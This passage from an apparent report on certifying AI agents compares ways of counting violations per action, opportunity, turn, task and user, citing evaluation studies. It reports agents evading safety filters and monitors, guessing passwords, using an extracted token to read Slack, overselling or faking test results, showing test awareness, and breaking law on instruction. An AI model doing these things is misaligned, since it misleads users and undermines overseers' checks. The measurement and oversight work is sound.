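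Per-opportunity rates save the auditor a lot of reading. Finding no violations in 3,000 opportunities supports a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the auditor reads 3,000 actions instead of 300,000. But this works only if the auditor has correctly separated the actions that could break the law from those that couldn't. Suppose the auditor checks the sorting by reading 3,000 of the 1,980,000 supposedly harmless actions and finds no violations. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless actions could still be unlawful, which would add 1,980 violations a month to the known 20. Showing that they include no more than another 20 would take about 300,000 clean actions, which would cancel the saving. In practice, the auditor therefore has to rely on an argument about why certain actions can't break the law in question.

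### The limit on medication errors in nursing homes

US law already has a threshold of this kind. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires nursing homes that take payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, to keep their medication error rates below 5 percent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs those programs, tells inspectors how to calculate the rate.

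CMS (2017) defines a nursing home's medication error rate as the errors inspectors observe, divided by the "opportunities for errors" and multiplied by 100. The opportunities are the doses inspectors watch staff give, plus the doses prescribed but not given. An omitted dose therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A log of actions would miss it, because a failure to act leaves no entry. Inspectors can count omissions because the list of doses comes from the prescriber, which also prevents the home from improving its rate by adding easy doses.

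CMS has settled other questions that a certifier of agents would face:

- Errors that inspectors step in to prevent still count, according to CMS. This is the opposite of counting only completed acts, and it suits an inspection, where the inspector can hardly let a resident swallow the wrong drug for the sake of the statistics.
- Inspectors may not round up. Three errors in 65 opportunities is 4.6%, and CMS (2017) does not allow an inspector to treat that as 5%.
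- Nutritional supplements do not count as opportunities, but vitamins and minerals do, according to the observation form of CMS (2023).

A vitamin tablet counts as much as an insulin injection, so a home can still lower its error rate somewhat by giving many low-risk doses correctly. The regulation addresses this by separately requiring that residents be free of any significant medication errors, meaning errors that cause discomfort or endanger health or safety. This requirement has no denominator. A certifier could likewise limit the rate of ordinary violations by agents and prohibit a short list of grave ones outright.

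The 5% rule is statistically weak because an inspection can cover as few as 25 opportunities, the minimum CMS has required since 2013. One error in 25 is 4% and two are 8%, so an inspection of that size allows only one error. If errors are independent, a home that gets 10% of doses wrong, twice the limit, has a 27% chance of passing, and a home that gets only 2% wrong has a 9% chance of failing. Even a perfect record on 25 doses shows only that the error rate is at most about 11%, at 95% confidence. Under the procedure CMS dropped in 2013, inspectors who found errors in the first 20 to 25 opportunities watched another 20 to 25, which could turn two errors in 25 into two in 50, or 4%.

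The rule is useful mainly as an example of how to define a denominator. An inspector checks what happened on a particular day, but certifying an agent means making a claim about its future conduct, which requires a much larger sample.

### Who decides what an opportunity is

Debt collection has no prescriber. Take the ban on threatening a lawsuit that the agency doesn't intend to bring, and suppose for simplicity that all 20 of the collection agent's monthly violations are of this kind. Someone has to say which actions were opportunities to break it:

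| Definition of an opportunity | Opportunities per month | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any message to a debtor | 600,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Any message that mentions consequences of not paying | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any message that mentions a lawsuit when the file shows no plan to sue | 400 | 1 in 20 |

The broadest definition has the same fault as the per-action rate because it counts messages, such as a thank-you note for a payment, that offer little opportunity for a threat. The narrowest comes close to counting only situations in which the agent has already gone wrong. If the certifier went further and counted only messages that made an empty threat, the rate would be 100% for every agent that ever made one. The middle definition seems best here, but mostly because it matches an ordinary idea of temptation, and a developer and a consumer group could easily disagree about it.

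Neither of them should make the final decision on the definition, and the agent's developer has the clearest interest in a broad one. It makes more sense for the authority that sets the threshold to define the opportunity too, before the audit and in terms that software can detect. "Any outgoing message that contains one of these terms" is cruder than "any message with a real chance of breaking the law", but two auditors will get the same count from it.

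An opportunity has to be defined separately for each law, since one letter can be an opportunity to violate several. For the limit of seven calls in seven days, an opportunity could be each week in which the agent calls about a given debt. Counting each chance to make an eighth call wouldn't make sense, because the log would include only the eighth calls the agent made, not the ones it could have made but didn't.

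An agent's own choices also change the number of opportunities. Suppose the developer teaches the collection agent to mention consequences less often, so that qualifying messages fall from 20,000 to 10,000 a month and violations from 20 to 15. Debtors receive a quarter fewer unlawful threats, but the rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 opportunities because the agent has avoided proportionally more easy cases than hard ones. A per-opportunity rate measures how the agent behaves in risky situations, but not how well it avoids them. A certificate that uses this rate should therefore also state how often opportunities arise, for example per 100,000 actions or per letter.

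### Rates per turn

Model developers often publish rates per turn. A turn, which some developers call a completion, is one response by the model and may contain no actions or several. If the collection agent averaged four actions per turn, its 2,000,000 actions would span 500,000 turns, and its rate would be 1 violation per 25,000 turns.

OpenAI has tested whether it can forecast such rates before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with past ChatGPT conversations from which identifying details have been removed. They pick user messages at random, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection, and delete everything after the chosen message. The new model writes the next response, and another model grades only that response for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same grader labels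 real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of the 20 categories are not violations of law. They include lying about the use of tools and several kinds of forbidden content. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its final forecasts after the release but before the team looked at the outcomes. Some of the results, per 100,000 turns, were:

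| Misbehavior | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The largest forecast error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If a regulator had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 turns, the forecast would have been well under it, but the released model's rate would have been three and a half times the limit. Assuming the same rate as the old model would have been more accurate. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI can probably reduce. OpenAI's *Predicting model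 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error across all the forecasts, a factor of 1.5.

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns, and their search of roughly 700,000 conversations found none. The threshold assumes that the search will notice any new kind that appears at least ten times. At a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 turns, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. If there are up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most 5%.

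By the rule of three, 700,000 turns with no cases would support a rate of 0.43 per 100,000, almost seven times lower. The higher figure is more realistic, since an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may well overlook a single instance. It also means that misbehavior as frequent as the collection agent's violations per action, 1 per 100,000, could go unnoticed even though it would appear about seven times in the sample. For kinds of misbehavior it already knows, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

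Sampling single turns is also a problem for agents. The simulation can't show misbehavior that the new model would build up over several turns, since the old model wrote everything before the final response. The researchers report that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but a chat is a weaker test of this than eight calls to the same debtor in a week. A turn is also a much bigger unit for an agent than for a chatbot, so one misbehavior per 100,000 turns would mean something very different. OpenAI tried the method on about 120,000 runs of its coding agent by its own employees, and a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

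Harmless turns dilute these rates just as harmless actions do. Calculator hacking is possible only when a user's question involves a calculation and the model has a browser. If 1 turn in 100 met both conditions, the observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns would equal a rate of 3.5% per opportunity.

### Comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's

Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain access to a service by illegitimate means. In one case, the model used a command-line tool to open a website after being told not to, and did not tell the user. In another, an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service during a test and guessed common passwords to get back in.

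These rates don't show whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4 behaves better. Claude Opus 5's rate of fewer than 0.01% is fewer than 10 per 100,000, which is below the 35.2 OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's rate for extremism is 4.6, which might be lower than Claude Opus 5's rate.

The numerators count different things. OpenAI's figures each cover one category of misbehavior in a chat, while Anthropic's covers attempts to evade restrictions, which can happen only when a restriction blocks something the model is trying to do. The figures also come from nearly opposite kinds of use. OpenAI's ChatGPT study excluded OpenAI employees, business customers and the company's coding agent, whereas Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, including some test transcripts.

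The denominators may also differ. OpenAI grades everything after the user's last message as one turn, which can include dozens of completions when an agent is working. Anthropic does not say exactly what it counts as a completion or how many it monitored. If a single request produced 20 completions and one of them broke a rule, the violation rate would be 5% per completion and 100% per request.

OpenAI's numbers are estimates from a random sample, while Anthropic's is an upper limit on what its monitors caught. Anthropic also says the rate is comparable to that of its earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, which is probably more informative, assuming it monitored both models in the same way.

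A fair comparison would run both models on the same conversations with the same graders. Williams and colleagues tried a version of this, only on OpenAI's models, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, and correctly predicted which of two models was better about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could run the same test on Claude, but WildChat consists of chats, and it is unclear whether a similar approach would work for agents.

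## Rates per task and per episode

Agencies use the collection agent to handle accounts and don't much care how many tool calls that takes, so a rate per task is closer to their concerns than a rate per action. A rate per task is also harder to distort. For example, logging every step twice doesn't change the agent's rates of 1 violation per 10,000 tasks and 1 per 1,000 episodes.

Both rates depend on how much work a task or episode contains. Researchers usually report them as prevalence, the share of tasks or episodes with at least one violation, because graders who read a whole run tend to mark it as either clean or not.

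### How the chance of a violation grows with length

As in a clean audit, n independent actions that each have probability p of being a violation are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If an episode has n actions, the share of episodes with at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the collection agent's rate of 1 violation per 100,000 actions, this gives:

| Actions per episode | Average violations per episode | Episodes with at least one violation |
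|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |

While n × p is small, the share is very close to n × p, so an episode ten times as long is about ten times as likely to contain a violation. As n × p grows, the share rises more slowly, because more violations fall in episodes that already had one. The formula overstates the share if violations cluster in the same episodes, as they probably do.

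All four rows could describe the same agent. If a certificate allows violations in at most 1 episode in 1,000 but doesn't specify episode length, an agent could meet that limit at 100 actions per episode and exceed it by a factor of 95 at 10,000.

Episode lengths vary this much in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had recorded with their coding agents. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 each. The first release of the same data averaged about 61 per session, based on totals in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026). At a constant 1 violation per 100,000 tool calls, the share of sessions with a violation would have risen from 0.06% to 0.11% between the releases. Newer sessions may not be longer, since the later release also draws on many more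 projects and a different mix of agents. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a benchmark run in which the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

The average episode length isn't always enough either. Suppose half of an agent's episodes take 100 actions and half take 10,000, and the agent commits 1 violation per 1,000 actions. About 10% of the short episodes and nearly all of the long ones contain a violation, which is 55% of all episodes. Putting the average length of 5,050 actions into the formula gives 99%. At 1 violation per 100,000 actions, the two methods give 4.8% and 4.9%, so the variation in length matters mainly for agents that are much less reliable than the collection agent.

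### Whether the risk per action stays constant

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version of the formula that doesn't require violations to be independent. They count only safety-critical opportunities, meaning points where the agent could break a given rule. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, whatever the agent has done so far, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

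This version usually has a much smaller n. In the first SWE-chat release, 0.3% of tool calls were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A rule about such commands would therefore have an n of about 0.2 per session instead of 61.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a violation is certain to happen eventually if the minimum chances at successive opportunities add up to infinity, as they do when the chance never falls below some fixed level. A chance that is always positive doesn't guarantee a violation. If it were 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent would have only a 50% chance of ever committing one. So an agent whose chance of a violation falls quickly enough could run forever without one, though nobody has shown that real agents do this.

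Shen and colleagues wrote 103 scenarios in which a user sets a safety condition, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. Each scenario had four versions, with a short or long conversation before the task, and with the condition either restated in the task or left in the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 finished the task while breaking the condition in 1.0% of runs in three of the versions. The rate rose to 12.4% when the conversation was long and the condition was not restated. Length alone did not raise the rate, which was still 1.0% in long conversations when the condition was restated.

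A user's condition is not a law, but a similar lapse by the collection agent could break one. American rules generally forbid a collector from calling in the afternoon if the debtor has written that afternoon calls are inconvenient. So whether a call is legal can depend on a message the agent read hundreds of actions earlier.

Failures also appeared late in other tests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, traces 16 runs that ended in unsafe behavior. None had failed by the fourth turn, so a tester who stopped every run there would have recorded no failures. Three had failed by the fifth turn, and it took until the eleventh for half to fail.

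*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) runs the same 180 scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns, against an automated attacker that gets more attempts in a longer run. In scenarios designed to expose instability over long interactions, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% with the 4-turn limit to 80.0% with the 10-turn limit. A constant chance per turn would have predicted about 92%. The lower figure is unsurprising, because a run can end before its limit, and the scenarios in which an agent stays safe for four turns are probably ones it handles better. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a certifier who wants a rate for long episodes should test long episodes.

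### Where an episode begins and ends

A developer can lower the rate per episode by restarting the agent more often. Splitting each episode of 10,000 actions into 100 episodes of 100 actions cuts the share of episodes with a violation from 9.5% to 0.1%, but debtors receive just as many unlawful letters. Restarting might make the agent worse if the new episode starts without the debtor's message about afternoon calls.

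In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one job to a subagent, a separate copy with its own instructions. If the software logs each subagent as an episode, the denominator grows every time the main agent delegates. It makes more sense to count the main run and its subagents as one episode.

Tasks are harder to count because they depend on what someone asked for. SWE-chat has about 13 user prompts per session. An auditor could count each prompt as a task, or the whole session as one task that the user kept correcting. The rate per task would differ by up to a factor of 13 between the two methods.

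A per-episode certificate could state a maximum length, for example that at most 1 in 1,000 episodes of up to 100 actions contains a violation. By the rule of three, about 3,000 clean episodes of that length would support this claim. If an agency then runs the agent for 10,000 actions in one episode, the same evidence supports only a limit of about 9.5% on the chance of a violation, assuming the risk per action doesn't rise with length.

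Reading long episodes is slow, and an auditor can't rely on the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the closing reports in SWE-chat sessions with the logs and found that a report referred to only about one action in eleven.

### When two units rank two agents differently

Suppose an agency is choosing between two agents that do the same job:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
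| Actions per task | 10 | 50 |
| Violations per 100,000 actions | 2 | 1 |
| Violations per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 5 |

Agent B has half of agent A's violation rate per action but two and a half times its rate per task. A certifier with a limit of 1.5 per 100,000 actions would approve B and reject A, while one with a limit of 3 per 10,000 tasks would approve A and reject B. If the agencies have 200,000 accounts to handle each month, A will commit 40 violations and B 100, so debtors are better off with A.

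Actions per task can differ by nearly this much in practice. In the DeployBench tests, DeepSeek took almost four times as many steps per task as Grok.

The per-task comparison is fair only if both agents' tasks are the same size. If B handles an account from the first letter to the final payment in one task, and A needs five, then A commits 10 violations per 10,000 accounts and B commits 5, so B is the better choice. The certifier has to define a task by its result, such as one account closed, and apply that definition to every agent.

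### What a pass-or-fail mark leaves out

Prevalence counts an episode with 20 violations the same as an episode with one. The collection agent would therefore look twenty times safer if its 20 monthly violations all happened in one episode than if each happened in a different episode.

Counting episodes and counting time steps can rank the same violations differently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records whether a simulated robot is breaking a safety limit at each 0.05-second step. The robot exceeded the limit on contact force in 12.2% of episodes, and moved objects it should have left alone too far in 9.7%. But in the median episode with a force violation, the robot was over the limit for only 0.8% of the steps, compared with 31.1% in the median episode with a displacement violation. The longest unbroken violation typically lasted one step for force and 42 steps, or about two seconds, for displacement.

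Prevalence is also insensitive to improvement when violations are common. At 1 violation per 1,000 actions, 99.995% of 10,000-action episodes contain at least one. If the developer halves the number of violations, the share falls only to 99.3%.

On the other hand, a pass-or-fail mark limits how much one odd episode, such as a stuck loop, can skew the statistics. It is also easier to judge whether a run contains any violation than to count them all. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both at which steps violations occur and how often an episode contains any. That seems right for certificates too, since the two figures together show whether violations are spread out or concentrated.

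Researchers also have to decide how to count runs they can't fully judge. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion. It drops a run from the denominator if some judgments remain unresolved and no violation has been found. If 100 runs include 10 unsafe ones and 20 unresolved ones, the rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of the 20 were unsafe.

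### Severe misbehavior in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organization Transluce of about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without permission, for instance by disabling a test.

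Claude Opus 5, a language model, read each transcript against a detailed rubric and judged whether the behavior was present and whether it was severe. Severe cases were blatant and persistent, showed signs of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. While refining the rubric, the team had a second model argue against each severe verdict and then decide whether to overturn it.

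| Sessions with the behavior | Public sessions, severe | Public sessions, any severity | Transluce's sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, any severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Each session gets one verdict, however often the agent misbehaved. In an example from the rubric, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for the user each time and wrote the choices into a file that other agents would treat as settled. That counts as one session with severe overselling. Sessions in the first SWE-chat release averaged about 61 tool calls. At that length, a rate of 1.9% of sessions means at least one severe evasion per 3,200 tool calls, and the actual rate could be much higher.

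The gap between the two sets of sessions is hard to interpret because the users, projects and models differed. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Transluce notes that many sessions involve no monitoring or review, so they can't contain an evasion. If only a third of the public sessions had a check to evade, severe evasion would have occurred in 5.7% of them.

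Neither behavior is a violation in the sense used for certificates. A human contractor who faked test results might be in breach of contract and, in bad cases, guilty of fraud, but the rubric's criteria are whether a reasonable user would be misled or a check weakened, regardless of legality.

### Serious flags in OpenAI's simulated tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate per task. Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation as in its ChatGPT study on 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor graded the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud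 data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135%. Neither received a level 4. If the tasks are independent, sampling error alone puts GPT-6 Astra's rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be plausibly due to sampling error, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks in which neither model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer of these flags, so test awareness probably doesn't explain the difference, although this check can't rule out test awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning.

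The unit is smaller than the word "task" suggests, because only the last turn counts. If a real task had five turns, each with a 0.063% chance of a serious flag, about 0.3% of whole tasks would contain one. The choice of tasks matters even more. In a separate set of workplace tests that OpenAI deliberately made adversarial, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized transaction, 3.4% of the time. The two tests count different things, but a certifier who saw only one would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

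OpenAI's flags also measure misbehavior, some of which may be unlawful. In one flagged case, GPT-6 Astra was debugging duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An employee who did this without permission could, in some circumstances, break computer access laws. But the severity scale is based on what a user would object to, and a user might not object to an agent breaking the law on their behalf.

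### Tests of compliance with EU law

The third measurement does concern the law. LARA, a test platform built by the Aithos Foundation, puts an agent in a simulated business where it can send email, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each of the ten original scenarios is tied to one provision of the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. In one, a telecom agent handling a routine plan upgrade has instructions to collect data about the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. A panel of AI judges reads the whole run and decides whether the agent took a prohibited action.

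*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a follow-up to results that the foundation published in May 2026, reports the effect of also giving the agents an explicit instruction to follow EU law. The instruction named the jurisdiction, supplied the text of the relevant provisions and gave examples of breaches, including the patterns in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44% of runs, so the violation rate fell from 69% to 56%. The best model reached about 70% compliance, and no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) exceeded 39%.

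The foundation designed every run so that following the business's instructions would require a violation. The figures are therefore close to per-opportunity rates, and they don't mean that agents break the law in half of their ordinary work. If 1 in 1,000 of the collection agent's episodes involved an instruction like this, and the agent followed it 56% of the time, that would add about 11 violating episodes a month. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, although some are surely more common than others.

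A reader of the follow-up objected that its title misleadingly suggests agents that break the law on their own, when in these scenarios the deployer tells them to. Another replied that the situation is realistic, because a company's legal department could require compliance while its marketing department asks for something illegal. Both points seem correct. *Law-Following AI* argues that a certificate should screen out "henchmen", meaning agents that break the law because their principal asked, so the test is relevant even though its rate provides little information about everyday use.

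Some of LARA's violations also fall outside the usual definition, which covers only acts that would be unlawful if a human did them. In one scenario, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI, a violation no human assistant could commit. A certifier would have to add duties that apply only to AI to its list of laws.

The foundation separately checked whether models followed their own developers' usage policies. The share of runs that broke them ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These rates measure misbehavior, not illegality, and the judges' verdicts are less certain than the legal ones because the policies are vague. A compliance lawyer helped check the legal verdicts.

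| Measurement | One unit | Units with misbehavior | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, public data | A coding session | 1.9% and 1.8% | Severe monitor evasion and overselling |
| Transluce, own traffic | A coding session | 0.0% and 0.1% | The same |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The last turn of an internal coding task | 0.063% | Conduct a user would strongly object to |
| LARA, with instruction | A simulated run designed to require a violation | 56% | Breaches of EU law |

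### Tasks attempted and tasks completed

The denominator of a rate per task can be every task the agent attempted or only the ones it completed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) give figures for both in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, with four attempts at each task. The benchmark counts a task as a success if it ends in the right state, for instance with the right flight canceled. Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 check whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described that policy and the customer's data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

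Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. Cao and colleagues call such cases "corrupt successes". The rules come from the benchmark, not from any law, and some of the breaches are mild, though misinforming customers about refunds can be unlawful. Subtracting the clean success rate from the reported one gives the corrupt successes per task attempted:

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Corrupt successes per task attempted | Corrupt successes per task completed |
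|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 21% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 16% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 18% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 31% | 78% |

On the airline tasks, Kimi's rate of corrupt successes is close to GPT-5's per task attempted (18% against 16%) but clearly higher per task completed (38% against 27%). GPT-5's rate on the shop tasks is higher than Kimi's airline rate per task attempted, but lower per task completed. Counting per attempt makes Kimi look better because it completes fewer tasks, and a task it fails to complete can't be a corrupt success.

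Neither column counts breaches in failed tasks. Mistral complied with the airline's policy in 36% of all its attempts, so it broke the policy in 64%, about twice the 31% in the table. More than half of its failed attempts must have included a breach. Wrongly changing a customer's booking does harm even if the agent then fails to finish the task.

A certifier should therefore count violations in every attempt, whether or not the agent completed the task. Dividing by attempts has a drawback, because an agent that gives up at the first difficulty will have a low rate and get little done. If the agencies rerun each failed task until it succeeds, the number that matters to debtors is

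violations per completed task = violations in all attempts ÷ tasks completed.

At Mistral's airline rates, an agent would need an average of 2.5 attempts to complete a task and would break the policy in 1.6 of them. A certificate that states a rate per task attempted should also give the completion rate, so that a buyer can calculate how many attempts break the policy per completed task.

The available data can limit which denominator an auditor can use. Baumann and colleagues point out that if a developer abandons an agent's work entirely, the session log never reaches the public repository, so SWE-chat doesn't include it. Transluce's rates for the public sessions are therefore closer to rates per completed session, and nobody knows how often agents misbehaved in the abandoned ones.

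## Rates per user, per person affected and per hour

A per-user rate divides violations by the number of people or organizations the agent acts for. For the collection agent, this is 1 violation per 50 agencies per month. An episode ends, but an agency can stay a customer for years and accumulate violations, so a per-user rate needs a time window.

Suppose the violations are independent and equally likely at every agency. Each agency then has an average of 0.02 violations a month, and the share of agencies with at least one after t months is

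1 − e^(−0.02t),

where e is about 2.718. If a single agency accounts for all the violations, the share is 0.1% however long the window:

| Window | Average violations per agency | Agencies affected, if violations are independent | Agencies affected, if one agency has them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| One year | 0.24 | 21% | 0.1% |
| Three years | 0.72 | 51% | 0.1% |
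| Five years | 1.2 | 70% | 0.1% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of its customers had no violation last month, and a critic could reply that, if violations are independent, about half of them will have one within three years. The agent would pass a certificate that allowed violations at 3% of agencies a month but fail one that allowed them at 10% a year.

Publishing both the monthly and yearly shares also helps show whether the same agencies are affected repeatedly. The violations move from agency to agency if the yearly share is about 11 times the monthly share, but if the two shares are equal, the same agencies have violations month after month.

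A vendor can lower a per-user rate by signing up customers who barely use the product. If another 1,000 agencies open accounts and run the agent once each, the rate drops to about 1 per 100 users, although the original agencies and their debtors are no better off. The rate also depends on how a user is defined. If every agency has 50 employees with their own logins and the auditor counts logins, the rate is 1 per 2,500. A per-user certificate should therefore include the definition of a user and how much a typical user runs the agent.

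### ChatGPT users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, both per user and per message. These rates describe users' behavior, not violations by the model.

| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
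| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |

The share of users is higher because people send many messages in a week and are counted if even one shows a sign of distress. In the last row, the message figure also uses a broader definition than the user figure. Under the narrower definition, the share of messages would presumably be below 0.05%, so the real gap is probably more than threefold.

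Together, the two rates suggest how concentrated the signs are:

messages with signs per affected user = messages per user × share of messages ÷ share of users.

If the average user sent 35 messages a week, someone with signs of psychosis or mania would send about five messages showing those signs that week. This is only a rough estimate because the published shares are heavily rounded.

A weekly rate can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people are counted each week. If ChatGPT has the same users every week and 0.15% of them show suicidal intent each week, the yearly share is 0.15% if those showing intent are always the same people and 7.8% if they are different people every week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users at 1.2 million.

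Counting by user can also capture signs that no single message reveals. OpenAI notes in a later discussion that signals of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. A grader who reads messages one at a time would miss them, just as an auditor who judges calls one at a time misses the eighth call in a week.

### Violations concentrated among a few users

Twenty violations in a month call for a different response if one agency has all of them than if 20 agencies have one each.

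In the first case, every agency bears the same risk, which is fair to the agencies and their debtors but makes the problem hard to notice. The average agency goes about four years between violations, so it has little reason to suspect the agent. The debtors complain about 20 different companies. A regulator who sorts the complaints by company sees one complaint about each, and can see the pattern only by sorting them by agent and version. Only the developer can fix the problem, because the agencies have done nothing unusual.

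In the second case, the agency's 2,000 actions include 20 violations, or 1 per 100 actions. That is a thousand times the certified threshold of 1 per 100,000, even though the agent meets the threshold overall. The average doesn't describe any agency's experience, since the other 999 have no violations. Concentrating the violations in one agency is also unfair to its debtors, who bear the whole risk and didn't choose who would collect from them.

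Complaints about a single agency are easy to spot, but random inspections will probably miss that agency. If a regulator inspects 50 of the 1,000 agencies, the chance of including the one with violations is 5%. If the violations were spread over 20 agencies, the chance of including at least one of them would be about 64%.

The certifier should count violations at one agency even if the vendor blames the agency, for example for telling the agent to threaten everyone. *Law-Following AI* would have the agent refuse such instructions, and an agent that obeys them for one customer will probably obey them for another. Suspending that agency's access protects its debtors right away without punishing the other 999 agencies, but it doesn't repair the agent.

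Some clustering happens by chance. If 20 violations a month fall on agencies at random, some agency will have two of them in about one month in six. Three at one agency would happen in fewer than one month in 700, so an agency with three is worth investigating.

Crime is much more concentrated than it would be by chance. Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy (1982), in *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts*, studied the police records of 9,945 boys who were born in 1945 and lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. The boys had 10,214 recorded offenses, or 1,027 per 1,000 boys, but only 34.9% had any record. The 627 boys with five or more offenses made up 6.3% of the group and had committed 51.9% of the offenses. Among boys born in 1958, the 7.5% with five or more offenses had committed 61%.

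If the 10,214 offenses had fallen on the boys at random, about 64% of the boys would have had a record and only about 40 would have had five or more. An offense also predicted further offenses. About a third of the boys had a first offense, about 53% of those had a second, and from the third offense onward the chance of another offense rose from about 71% to 82%.

If violations were concentrated among an AI agent's users as offenses were among the Philadelphia boys, an agency's first violation would be a useful warning of later ones, which it would not be if violations were independent. There is a little evidence that some agent misbehavior clusters by user, since one person accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in Transluce's public coding sessions. The Philadelphia figures may overstate the concentration, because police may pay closer attention to boys they already know.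 An auditor who reads more logs from agencies with a bad record would create the same distortion, and should read a random sample of the other agencies' logs just as carefully.

### Counting the people harmed

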